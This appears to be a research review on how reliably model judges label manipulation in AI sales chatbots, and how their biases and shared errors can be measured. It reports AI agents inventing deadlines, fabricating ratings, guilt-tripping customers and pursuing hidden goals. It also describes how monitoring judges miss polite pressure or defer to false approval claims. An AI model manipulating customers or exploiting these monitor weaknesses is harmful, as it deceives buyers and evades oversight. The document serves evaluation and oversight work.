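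Human raters and the model judge scored how far the assistant pursued a hidden goal, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human scores averaged 4.54 when the assistant had been told to manipulate and 1.42 when it had not. The model judge's scores averaged 2.17 and 1.17. The judge also scored the manipulative conversations higher, but if a tester counted scores of 3 or more as steering, its average for those conversations would be too low to count. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the gap between the human and model scores, because they agreed well on this question (alpha = 0.80).

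### Detecting manipulation in chatbot conversations

Contro and colleagues tested models against people's yes/no labels of their simulated conversations. For manipulation in general, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 96% of the conversations that people had labelled manipulative (its recall, or sensitivity), and people agreed with 87% of its flags (its precision). Neither figure directly shows how often it flagged conversations that people had labelled not manipulative.

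We estimate from the published counts that Gemini gave the same label as people about 88% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.7, assuming people considered about 67% of the conversations manipulative. Pairs of people agreed with each other about 87% of the time, with an alpha of 0.61. Gemini seems to match people about as well as people match each other, although the two results come from different sets of conversations.

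On the same assumptions, Gemini flagged about 29% of the conversations that people considered acceptable. More than half of the acceptable conversations came from prompts that asked the chatbot only to be helpful, and these were probably the easiest to recognise as acceptable. If Gemini flagged none of them, it flagged about two-thirds of the other acceptable conversations, in which the chatbot was pushing an outcome but people didn't call it manipulative. That share would be lower if Gemini also flagged some of the helpful ones.

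The researchers also trained a much smaller model that could run on a customer's own device. They describe it as comparable to Gemini because the two had similar F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, when averaged over the general manipulation label and seven tactics (0.61 and 0.62). On the general label alone, however, the small model scored 0.81 and Gemini scored 0.91. The small model's score is barely above the roughly 0.80 that a program would get by flagging every conversation.

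Gemini's results for individual tactics seem less poor when compared with people's. The table below shows how often a person confirmed a "yes" label from another person or from Gemini. The figures for people are the estimates from the previous section, which did not include one for gaslighting.

| Tactic | Person confirms another person's "yes" | Person confirms Gemini's "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 68% | 60% |
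| Fear enhancement | 63% | 48% |
| Guilt-tripping | 50% | 58% |
| Reciprocity pressure | 40% | 61% |
| Negging | 38% | 44% |
| Emotional blackmail | 35% | 47% |

For four of the six tactics, people confirmed Gemini's labels more often than they confirmed each other's. The two rates come from different conversations and the human figures are rough, so this doesn't show that Gemini is better than a person at recognising negging. But much of the apparent model error could be disagreement among the raters, especially because most conversations had only one human reader.

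Fear enhancement is an exception. Gemini found 91% of the conversations in which people had reported it, but people rejected more than half of its flags. Gemini may have treated ordinary warnings as attempts to frighten the user, though this can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

Contro and colleagues conclude that their detectors aren't ready for real oversight because they would produce too many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 conversations were manipulative, Gemini, at its estimated error rates, would flag about 10 conversations correctly and nearly 290 wrongly.

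### Rational persuasion or manipulation?

A harder test leaves out the merely helpful messages, so the judge has to tell rational from manipulative persuasion. In *SafePersuasion*, Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025) collected 1,887 comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views. They counted logic, evidence, personal stories and thoughtful questions as rational persuasion, and appeals to negative emotion, scarcity, authority and group loyalty as manipulation.

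Two of the researchers labelled 300 comments in six rounds, discussing their disagreements for one to three hours after each round. In the last two rounds they agreed on 85% to 89% of comments, with a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71. They then divided another 1,700 comments between them, with only one person labelling each.

The researchers tested three models with definitions alone and then with two example comments of each kind. The error rates below are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

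| Model | Prompt | Manipulative comments missed | Rational comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Definitions | 21% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | With examples | 28% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Definitions | 10% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | With examples | 41% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Definitions | 11% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With examples | 23% | 34% |

When the prompt contained only definitions, all three models flagged too many comments as manipulative. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged nearly half of the rational comments. Adding four examples sharply reduced its false alarms, but it then missed four times as many manipulative comments. Its accuracy rose only from 66% to 73%, so the examples mostly changed the kind of mistake it made. An auditor could therefore get very different manipulation rates from the same model by adding a few examples to the prompt.

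GPT-4.1 did best, with 75% accuracy when given examples, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. This is well below the researchers' agreement with each other, but the researchers had the advantage of having discussed hundreds of comments together, while the model had only definitions and four examples. All three models are also older than those a tester would choose today.

Even a perfect match with these labels wouldn't show that a judge can tell pitch A from pitch B. Kong and colleagues define scarcity as manipulation whether or not the shortage is real, so both pitches would count as manipulation. Only 18 comments had the scarcity label. Negative emotional appeals were more common, with 418, but people wrote these comments to win an argument, not to make a sale.

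### Labels from covert sales research

Deol and colleagues asked models whether a chatbot had recommended a product on request, without a request, or not at all. With definitions alone, GPT-4 was right 65.4% of the time and had an average F1 score of 58.1%. Those scores would fit a model that handled two of the three categories well and missed most of the third. With one example of each category, its accuracy was 86.4%.

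There is no human agreement score to compare with these results, and the labels don't separate manipulation from persuasion. The researchers wrote half of the conversations using one of 11 sales tactics, from rational persuasion to pressure, but the three categories don't depend on which tactic the chatbot used. For example, if a customer mentions her poor sleep without asking for advice, pitches C and D could both count as unrequested recommendations.

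The study also tested whether seeing one judge's answers makes another more accurate. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a small trained model's answers, Llama's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 78.5%, almost the same as the small model's 78.6%. Llama may have adopted most of those answers, in which case its agreement with the small model would be of little use as a second opinion.

### Validation of something else

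A benchmark can report good agreement between people and its automated scores without testing any manipulation label. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) simulated 13,680 conversations in which AI agents tried to sell Samsung phones to reluctant customers. One agent, playing a store manager, relied mainly on authority and urgency.

Three colleagues of the researchers rated 50 of the conversations on whether the simulated customer stayed in character, whether the agent seemed realistic, and whether the outcome was plausible. Kappa was 0.71 for staying in character and 0.68 for the agent's realism. The human ratings for staying in character had a correlation of 0.81 with the automated score for the customer's resistance.

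These results support using the simulation to study how customers resist a sale. But a conversation could get full marks on all three ratings and still be manipulative. For example, a store manager who invents a deadline may be entirely realistic, and a customer could plausibly believe him and buy the phone. Teja and colleagues have a Sales Pressure Index, but none of the human ratings tests it, and they classify it as exploratory and leave its results for a later report.

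The benchmark's researchers chose the weights for a combined sales score partly because those weights gave the highest correlation with human judgments on the same 50 conversations used to validate the score. Choosing weights this way on a small sample risks overstating agreement, so the correlation is probably too high. The researchers would need to test the score on new conversations to find out by how much.

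### When can a model replace a human rater?

Calderon and colleagues (2025) designed the alternative annotator test to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people must label a sample. The tester sets one person aside and checks, for each conversation, whether that person or the model better matches the others. A tie counts as a success for both.

The model beats the rater who was set aside if its success rate is higher than theirs, or lower by less than a margin the tester chose in advance. The tester allows this margin because a model is cheaper and faster than a person, and uses a statistical test to reduce the risk that the result is due to chance. The tester then repeats the comparison with each of the other raters set aside. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

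Suppose raters 2 and 3 call pitch D manipulative, rater 1 calls it acceptable, and the model calls it manipulative. When the tester sets rater 1 aside and compares rater 1 and the model with the other two raters, the model does better because it matches both and rater 1 matches neither. When the tester sets rater 2 aside, the model and rater 2 tie because each matches rater 3 but not rater 1. Disputed conversations stay in the test, and the model doesn't have to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

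*CogManip* and *The Hidden Puppet Master* couldn't use the test with their existing labels, because only two people rated each conversation. Contro and colleagues had three people read each of 100 conversations, so those would be suitable. But if the seven raters shared the work evenly, each read only about 43 conversations, and the test might not detect a modest difference between Gemini and a person.

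The test is also too easy to pass when manipulation is rare. If 5% of conversations are manipulative and all the raters recognise them, a judge that never flags anything will still tie with each rater on the other 95%. With a margin of 10 percentage points and a large enough sample, that judge could pass despite missing every manipulative conversation. A tester would need to add manipulative conversations to the sample or check the judge's sensitivity separately.

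Passing also shows only that the model can stand in for those particular raters. If none of them had the shop's sales calendar, the model could pass by making the same guesses about pitches A and B as they did.

### Conversations that divide people

Researchers sometimes score a judge only on items where people agree, since these have a clear correct answer. This is a reasonable check for basic mistakes. Alnasser and colleagues found that the judge matched the two experts' shared answer 84% to 96% of the time on three of their four questions and on the simpler form of the fourth. But this kind of score leaves out the conversations near the boundary between persuasion and manipulation.

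For example, suppose human raters read 100 sales conversations and agree on 80 of them, calling 30 manipulative and 50 acceptable. They split over the other 20, which contain pitches like D. Two model judges match the raters on all 80 agreed conversations, so each scores 100%, but one flags all 20 disputed conversations as manipulative and the other flags none. The first judge therefore puts the agent's manipulation rate at 50% and the second puts it at 30%, a difference that their scores don't reflect.

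Researchers can also remove hard cases before testing a judge, as with the film and courtroom dialogues. Deol and colleagues corrected or regenerated conversations that didn't match their intended labels. Kong and colleagues used two older GPT models to select comments that looked like either rational persuasion or manipulation, and later dropped about 110 that weren't persuasion or were hard to interpret.

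Testers can avoid the problem by reporting results for disputed conversations separately. With three raters, they could show how often the judge flags conversations that none, one, two or all three people called manipulative. A judge that matches people well should flag a larger share of conversations as more raters call them manipulative. If it flags nearly every conversation that even one rater called manipulative, it is applying the strictest rater's threshold, and testers can say so when they report how often the agent manipulates.

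## What biases do model judges bring to sales dialogues?

A model judge can agree with people fairly often and still err mostly in one direction. If it is lenient towards one company's models or towards polite sellers, having it judge more transcripts won't cancel out those errors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) recounts three such biases that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. Judges preferred an answer because of its position, because it was longer, or because they had written it.

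Much of the later research uses a similar task, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Of the biases below, only reliance on surface cues and sensitivity to prompt wording have been tested in manipulation labeling. The effects of the others on sales transcripts are inferred from a different task.

### Text from the judge's own family

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This bias could matter when a retailer buys its sales agent and its judge from the same developer. One possible cause of self-preference is that judges favour text they can easily predict. In a sales dialogue, familiar phrasing might therefore make a pitch seem more natural and less pushy.

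*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. The study used four older open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family judged every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. Each comparison split one point between the two answers.

The obvious measure of favouritism is misleading here. Qwen gave its own family's answers an average of 0.62 points and other families' answers 0.46, while Yi treated its own family and the others about equally. But Qwen's answers were also better, and the other judges gave them an average of 0.544. The researchers therefore compared different judges' scores for the same family's answers:

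$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

Here $P(j,f)$ is the average score that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $f$. Qwen's lift is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076, and Yi's is 0.497 − 0.421, which is also 0.076. The lifts ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and averaged 6.7.

For model judges, each token (a word or part of a word) was about twice as predictable in text from their own model family as in other text. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the judges' preference for their own family's text shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, because an answer's quality might make it both more predictable to a judge and more likely to be preferred.

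Other results are less consistent. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *CAREBench* (2026), which grades whether models respond safely in situations involving children, found no strong pattern of self-preference among more recent judges. Labelling manipulation is probably more like grading safety than like choosing the better answer, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the 6.7-point lift applies to sales.

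Testers could check for favouritism by having several judges label conversations from several agents. If a judge favoured its own model family, the gap between its flag rate and the other judges' would be larger for that family than for a rival. Suppose a judge flags 10% of its own family's conversations and the others flag 15%. If it also flags 20% of a rival's conversations and the others flag 25%, the gap is five percentage points in both cases, so the judge is more lenient overall rather than biased towards its own family.

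A judge can also have trouble rating text written by a model from another family. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate replies in a negotiation exercise. Its quality ratings correlated with people's at 0.632 for human-written replies, but at −0.001 for replies written by a version of Llama 3. Adding six rated examples to the prompt raised the correlation for the Llama replies to 0.659, although the examples came from the same conversation. The exercise had only 23 scored turns, so these correlations are rough. Still, a judge that works on transcripts of human salespeople should be checked separately on transcripts of AI agents.

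### Order and length

A judge asked which of two pitches is more manipulative may favour the one it reads first. This matters, for example, when a tester compares an old version of an agent with a new one. The tester can check for this bias by swapping the pitches and seeing whether the judge still picks the same one.

In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges named a different winner 55.4% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time names different winners with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so it must often have followed the order instead of the content.

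Newer judges are much less swayed by the order of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the question unchanged. For two judges from 2024, the differences were 37 and 21.

The researchers also found an order bias in all eight typed decision models they tested, even though the models were prompted to ignore order. This kind of judge gives a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. A company with millions of transcripts might still choose one, because a typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the bias but doubles the cost.

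Early judges tended to reward longer answers, but all five of the 2026 language models penalised a good answer when the researchers padded it, despite being told to ignore length. The penalty may be partly fair, since padding can make an answer less clear.

The effect on sales dialogues is hard to predict. A judge that penalizes padding might rate a talkative seller more harshly, or might miss one manipulative sentence among many harmless ones. Testers can find out by adding neutral details about mattresses to a transcript. They shouldn't pad it by repeating the deadline, because repetition can add pressure.

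Longer conversations are also more likely to be wrongly flagged when testers flag any conversation that contains a flagged turn. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable seller turns and its errors are independent, testers will wrongly flag about 10% of acceptable conversations with 10 seller turns and 33% of those with 40. An agent could therefore look more manipulative just because its conversations have more turns.

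### Prompt wording

Prompt wording strongly affects whether model judges label comments as manipulative persuasion. Kong and colleagues found that adding a few examples to the prompt made one judge much less likely to flag comments.

Irrelevant statements in the prompt can also bias a judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied judges that can inspect the evidence themselves and found that a false claim about an earlier screening could still change their verdicts. If a prompt mentioned that the shop's compliance team had already approved a transcript, a judge might accept pitch B even if it could check the sales calendar.

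The role the prompt assigns to the judge can reverse its errors. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models judged whether each reply would succeed.

All eight models predicted less persuasion when prompted to act as an outside observer than when prompted to imagine being the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, wrongly predicted persuasion in 37.6% of its judgments as the poster and 8.6% as an observer. It missed persuasion that occurred in 8.0% of its judgments as the poster and 38.2% as an observer. A judge of sales dialogues might likewise report more pressure if prompted to imagine being the customer, although this study measured changes of opinion,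 not manipulation.

However, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models' scores on the same test questions barely changed across 12 prompt templates when a model judge compared each response with the correct answer. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.005 with the model judge and 0.28 with a more rigid automatic method.

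This is reassuring about judges that have a correct answer to compare against, but the researchers varied the questions given to the tested models, not the judge's instructions. A sales calendar could provide the correct answer for a deadline. Pitch D has no such record, so its judge depends more on how the prompt defines manipulation.

An auditor can test for prompt effects by wording the same instructions in several ways and running each version on the same transcripts. Any difference in the share of transcripts flagged comes from the wording or from the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

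### Phrases such as "today only"

A judge that relies on surface cues reacts to the words that usually accompany a tactic instead of checking for the tactic. It might flag "today only" even when the offer does end today. It could also miss an invented deadline that is phrased gently, such as "I'd hate for you to come back on Monday and find it gone".

Akbulut and colleagues report the closest measurement on manipulation labels. Their judge was 94.8% accurate on a sample of chatbot responses. They then built a harder test from up to 100 responses for each manipulative cue, all of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged for that cue. The test included many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. The updated judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time on this test, and people rejected about 30% of its flags.

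People also find borderline responses difficult, so the lower score doesn't prove that particular words misled the judge. Experts agreed with the judge more than the raters in this test did, and Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's labels are stable but conservative. Even so, a high score on a general sample is weak evidence that the judge will be accurate on responses that resemble a tactic, as sales pitches often do.

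Judges can also react to information unrelated to what the seller wrote. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled as written by an expert, then those labelled as written by a human, a model and an unknown source, in that order. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to those dated 1950. On one dataset, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4%.

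A sales transcript often has labels such as the name of the agent or the model behind it. Lukassen and colleagues found that crediting an answer to a famous model in the prompt substantially biased three of the eight typed decision models towards that answer, but none of the five 2026 language models. Removing these labels before judging is an easy precaution.

### Polite pressure

A model judge that associates manipulation with rudeness or strong emotion may accept a manipulative pitch that sounds caring and flag a curt but honest reminder that the sale ends on Sunday. In Pitch D, for example, the seller could lower his voice, thank the customer for trusting him and then tell her not to let her ex-husband be proved right.

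Current model judges respond to tone when they compare answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested judges on answers that a model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. A typical typed decision model chose the better answer 99% of the time before the rewriting, but only 42% of the time when the better answer had an emotional tone. Tone also biased the 2026 language models, no less than it biased the 2024 models.

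Some of this effect may be justified, because the rewriting could have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. None of the four tones is simply polite. These results don't show that judges treat calm, fluent pressure more leniently, though it is reasonable to suspect they do.

The prompt could also make a judge too strict about kindness, as *CogManip*'s warning about empathetic sentences might. Testers therefore need to check for errors in both directions by making pitch D warmer and pitch C colder.

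### When models agree with each other

Testers often compare several model judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. Agreement is only good evidence of accuracy if the judges tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each classify 80% of pitches correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pitches and are wrong together on 4%. If they make exactly the same errors, they look more reliable because they agree on every pitch, but they are wrong together on 20%.

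Chen and colleagues found evidence of shared errors in a related task. Pairs of models agreed with each other substantially more (kappa 0.190 to 0.548) than the models agreed with the original posters (kappa only 0.079 to 0.178).

The models must have been making many of the same errors. Half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, so if two models' errors were unrelated, the kappa between them would be roughly the product of their kappas with the posters, which is less than 0.05 for any pair. Even the lowest kappa between two models was about four times as high.

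Some of the errors the models shared involved emotional appeals. Replies that relied only on these appeals persuaded posters 41.7% of the time, but the models predicted success 24.3% of the time on average. Only about 1% of replies were like this, so the estimate is rough. Models also gave more weight than people did to credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. If model judges of sales dialogues share these tendencies, they could all underestimate how strongly pitch D affects the customer.

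The low agreement with posters doesn't show that models are worse than people at reading an argument, because a poster's reaction can depend on experiences that don't appear in the thread, and the researchers didn't test how well other people could predict it. Changing someone's mind is also different from manipulating them. But the models' errors overlap so much that the same label from several models shouldn't count as several independent opinions.

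Judges from 2026 have the same problem. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes altered the verdicts of typed decision models and language models on largely the same prompts (correlation of 0.95). *Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave judges misleading cues, such as a claim about what most people believe, and their accuracy fell. A check by another model from the same family recovered only a fraction of the loss.

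Models may share errors because their training data overlap, their developers train them in similar ways, or some prompts would mislead almost any reader. Testers can measure how often judges make the same errors without knowing the cause, but they need pitches whose correct answers have been established independently, for example by checking a deadline against a calendar. If two judges are wrong about 10% and 20% of these pitches, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 2%. A much higher figure means that the second judge is a weaker check on the first than it appears.

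### The same judge in different shops

A judge's accuracy in one market may not carry over to another. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had AI customers negotiate with AI sellers over cars, hotel rooms and industrial supplies to look for agents that abandoned their roles, such as a car buyer who tells the dealer, "I can include the backup camera for you". These conversations are closer to sales than most of the evidence on model judges, although abandoning a role is different from manipulation.

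The judge, GPT-4o, had a precision of 80.0% in car sales, compared with 86.7% overall and 93.3% in industrial supplies. In car sales it found every case that people had identified, so all its errors there were false positives, which made the problem look more common.

The published figures are consistent with 15 flagged conversations in each market, which would mean that people rejected three flags in car sales and one in supplies. A difference of two could easily be chance, so this sample is too small to show that car sales are harder to judge. Precision can still vary by market, so a tester who wants to know the precision for mattress sales would need to check a reasonable number of flags from that market.

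Shekkizhar and colleagues also gave a larger sample to four judges. GPT-4o found role abandonment in 28.0% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The two gave the same label 79.6% of the time, which the researchers treat as evidence that their conclusions don't depend on the judge. But these figures imply that only GPT-4.1 found role abandonment in about 19% of conversations, and only GPT-4o found it in about 1%. The two judges differ almost entirely in how readily they flag it, and this greatly changes the reported rate.

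### Changing one thing in a mattress pitch

A tester can separate these biases by changing only one feature of a pitch at a time. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) does this with irrelevant labels and proposes that a faithful judge should either keep its verdict or acknowledge that the label changed it. In sales, testers also need a change that should alter the verdict, because otherwise a judge could pass by giving every pitch the same verdict.

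Suppose the tester starts with pitch A, gives the judge the shop's sales calendar and the seller's instructions, and uses a codebook that treats a knowingly false deadline as manipulative.

| Change | Example | Should the label change? |
|---|---|---|
| **Tone** | "The sale ends on Sunday" becomes "Just so you know, the sale ends on Sunday" | No |
| **Length** | The seller adds two accurate sentences about mattress sizes | No |
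| **Named model** | The transcript credits the pitch to a different AI model | No |
| **Truth of the deadline** | The calendar and instructions now show that the sale continues, but the seller uses the same words | Yes, from acceptable to manipulative |

The tester should repeat the first three changes with pitch D, where the label should stay manipulative. A warmer tone might lead a lenient judge to overlook the pressure, and extra length might make the pressure harder to notice. Testing only pitch A would miss both errors, because pitch A has no manipulation flag for a more lenient judge to remove.

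People need to check the rewritten pitches before the judge sees them, because the correct label may change if a rewrite adds pressure. "Just so you know" changes little except the tone, but "I'd hate for you to lose this" gives the customer a reason to worry about refusing.

Judges sometimes change their labels when they receive the same transcript twice, so the tester should also send some transcripts again without any changes. Lukassen and colleagues subtract this ordinary inconsistency from the effect of the change:

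$$\text{excess} = \text{share unchanged on repetition} - \text{share unchanged after the edit}$$

For example, if a judge keeps 97% of its labels when it labels the same dialogues again, but only 85% when the seller is made politer, politeness accounts for about 12 changes in every 100 labels. The tester should also record the direction of each change. If all twelve changes removed a manipulation flag, that would mean the judge is lenient towards polite pressure, while six removed and six added would suggest that it reacts to tone less predictably.

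Changing whether the deadline is true should change the label, so this test needs a different score. The tester can count how often the judge accepts the true deadline and flags the false one. If the judge flags both, it is probably reacting to the words, and if it accepts both, it may be ignoring the calendar.

The tester can then remove the calendar and instructions. If the prompt allows the answer "cannot tell", the judge should now give that answer for both deadline pitches.

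## Do narrower questions and pooled votes make judges more reliable?

Testers who can't remove a judge's biases often replace the broad question of whether a pitch is manipulative with several narrower ones, and count a label only when several judges give it. Salvi and colleagues did both when they analysed how chatbots had described e-books to shoppers. Their judges agreed more than those in most studies of manipulation labels, but someone still has to decide which of the narrow answers amount to manipulation.

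### How two researchers built eleven codes

Two researchers developed the codes from the conversations rather than from a list of known tactics. Each read a small sample alone and wrote free-form notes on how the chatbot described each book. They then compared notes, grouped recurring patterns and drafted a definition for each group. They repeated this on new conversations for several rounds, until both thought the codes were stable and complete.

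The final scheme has six codes for ways of promoting a book and five for ways of putting a customer off a book. Judges code each description separately, because a chatbot can praise a sponsored book and play down its rivals in the same message. A description can receive several codes or none.

Each code has a rule for when judges enter 1 (present) or 0 (absent). For social proof, they enter 1 if the chatbot uses a high rating as a reason to read the book and 0 if it only reports the rating. For hard fabrication, they enter 1 if the chatbot says a book rated 3.6 stars has 4.5, but 0 for minor rounding.

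The codebook also includes near misses. "This book is sponsored because of its outstanding reception" counts as sponsorship legitimization, but "This sponsored book has an outstanding reception" doesn't, because it praises the book without treating the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The rule for understated description is harder to apply. Judges enter 1 if the text is so flat and brief that it gives the reader no reason to be interested, and 0 if it is neutral in tone but has some substance. Two careful readers could easily disagree about how much substance is enough.

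### Agreement on 75 descriptions

To test the finished codebook, two researchers independently coded 75 descriptions they had held back. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) coded the same descriptions. Salvi and colleagues pooled the models' answers by counting a code only if all three entered 1. They compared the pooled labels with a human consensus, in which a code counted only if both researchers entered 1.

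The first three columns of scores below are kappas. The last column is an estimate from the published scores.

| Code | What the chatbot does | Two researchers | Three models | Pooled models and human consensus | Descriptions both researchers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Praises the book more than its catalogue entry justifies | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 13 |
| Social proof | Uses popularity as a reason to read it | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 3 |
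| Personalization | Ties it to the user's stated tastes | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 13 |
| Embellishment | Makes positive claims about its reception that nobody can check in the catalogue | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8 |
| Hard fabrication | Makes positive claims that the catalogue contradicts | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Sponsorship legitimization | Presents sponsorship as a sign of quality | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1 |
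| Active hedging | Adds caveats or warnings that put the user off | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 22 |
| Understated description | Gives no reason to be interested | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 23 |
| Negative contrast | Compares it unfavourably with another recommended book | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Negative embellishment | Makes negative claims about its reception that nobody can check in the catalogue | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3 |
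| Negative fabrication | Makes negative claims that the catalogue contradicts | – | – | – | 0 |

The average kappa was 0.87 between the two researchers and 0.71 among the three models. The models' pooled votes reached 0.88 against the human consensus, with an average F1 score of 0.90.

Hard fabrication should be one of the easier codes, since judges can compare each claim with the catalogue. The researchers agreed on it perfectly, but the models' kappa was only 0.56. The models' published scores are consistent with one model flagging eight descriptions, another three and the third two. The first model may have counted rounding or loose descriptions of genre as fabrication. Requiring a unanimous vote removed all its extra flags and left the two descriptions that both researchers had flagged.

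The models agreed with one another about understated description, which is a matter of degree, about as well as the researchers did (kappa of 0.69 versus 0.67). Pooling the models' votes didn't help much here either. The unanimous vote missed five of the 23 descriptions that the human consensus marked as understated and flagged four others.

### How far to trust the scores

Kappa was 1.00 for both hard fabrication and sponsorship legitimization, but the researchers flagged only two descriptions for the first and one for the second. If one researcher had missed one of the two fabrications, kappa would have fallen to 0.66. If one had missed the only case of sponsorship legitimization, kappa would have fallen to 0, even though the two researchers would still have agreed on 74 of the 75 descriptions.

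The averages are more stable. Excluding the codes with three or fewer agreed cases changes the researchers' average only slightly, to 0.85, and raises the models' average to 0.75.

The human raters had also developed the codes together, so they probably shared an understanding of them that they never wrote down. The models had only the written rules, which may be one reason they agreed less. To find out how well the rules work alone, Salvi and colleagues would need to give the codebook to people who had no part in writing it.

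Salvi and colleagues also told the models "When in doubt, do not code", and kept a code only if all three models had assigned it. Both steps favour clear cases, and the unanimous vote missed two of the eight agreed cases of embellishment. This is a sensible choice for a researcher who wants to avoid exaggerating how often chatbots use a tactic, but an auditor looking for every possible fabrication would want the opposite.

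Strict rules don't always make models flag fewer cases than people do. All three models flagged active hedging in 29 descriptions, compared with 22 in the human consensus, so seven of their flags counted as errors. But the published scores are consistent with one of the two researchers having also flagged six of those seven. If so, most of the apparent errors arose because the consensus scored a case as 0 whenever the researchers disagreed.

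### What a list of tactics leaves undecided

Narrower questions make a test easier to repeat and its result easier to challenge. A developer can check an auditor's claim that an agent inflated a product's rating, but if the claim is only that the agent was manipulative, the two may first have to argue about what "manipulative" means.

But narrowing a question doesn't always make it easier to answer. The raters in *ChatbotManip* agreed less about each of the seven tactics than about manipulation in general. Agreement may be better on the e-book codes because most of them depend on the chatbot's wording or on a comparison with the catalogue, not on how a customer might feel. Short product descriptions are also easier to judge than whole conversations.

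A list of tactics doesn't show which ones are manipulative. The personalization code, if adapted for mattresses, would apply to pitch C and probably to pitch D, because both are based on what the customer said about herself. Judges could agree perfectly on whether the code applies and still learn nothing about how the two pitches differ.

The rule for combining codes into a verdict of manipulation can affect the result more than the codes themselves. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to persuade, positive amplification (exaggerated praise) was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books, while hard fabrication was only 3 points more common. A tester who counts exaggerated praise as manipulation would label nearly every sponsored description manipulative, but one who counts only fabrication would label very few. Salvi and colleagues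 avoid this choice by calling their codes persuasive strategies and reporting each one separately.

Adding up the codes doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a superlative the same weight as an invented award. It also counts one remark several times when tactics overlap. Pitch D could get three points for guilt-tripping, negging and fear enhancement, even though the seller made only one appeal to the customer's divorce.

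A narrow question can also depend on the broad one it was meant to replace. Under the rule for active hedging, judges enter 0 if the description is "genuinely balanced without manipulative framing", so they still need some idea of what manipulative framing is.

Still, it is better to argue about a written rule for combining labels than to leave each judge to apply an unstated one. If testers publish their tactic labels, a regulator who thinks exaggerated praise is harmless can drop that label and recalculate the result without having anyone reread the conversations, which a single manipulation label would not allow.

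### Five judges and one pitch

Suppose five judges read pitch D, and the codebook treats a pitch as manipulative if it uses at least one listed tactic. Three judges call the pitch manipulative, each because of a different tactic, and two call it acceptable.

| Judge | Overall label | Guilt-tripping | Negging | Fear enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulative | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Manipulative | No | Yes | No |
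| 3 | Manipulative | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Acceptable | No | No | No |
| 5 | Acceptable | No | No | No |
| **Votes for manipulation or the tactic** | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

If the tester takes a majority vote on the overall label, the pitch is labeled manipulative. If the tester takes a majority vote on each tactic first, no tactic gets a majority, so the same answers label the pitch acceptable. Testers who use both narrow questions and pooled votes therefore need to decide whether to vote on each tactic or on the overall label. Voting on tactics first will tend to hide manipulation when judges agree that something is wrong but name different tactics, as they are likely to do with pitch D.

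A different panel could also easily reverse a three-to-two majority. If 60% of all suitable judges would call the pitch manipulative, a random panel of five will reach that verdict only about 68% of the time. The rest of the time, the panel will clear the seller, even if no judge has made a mistake.

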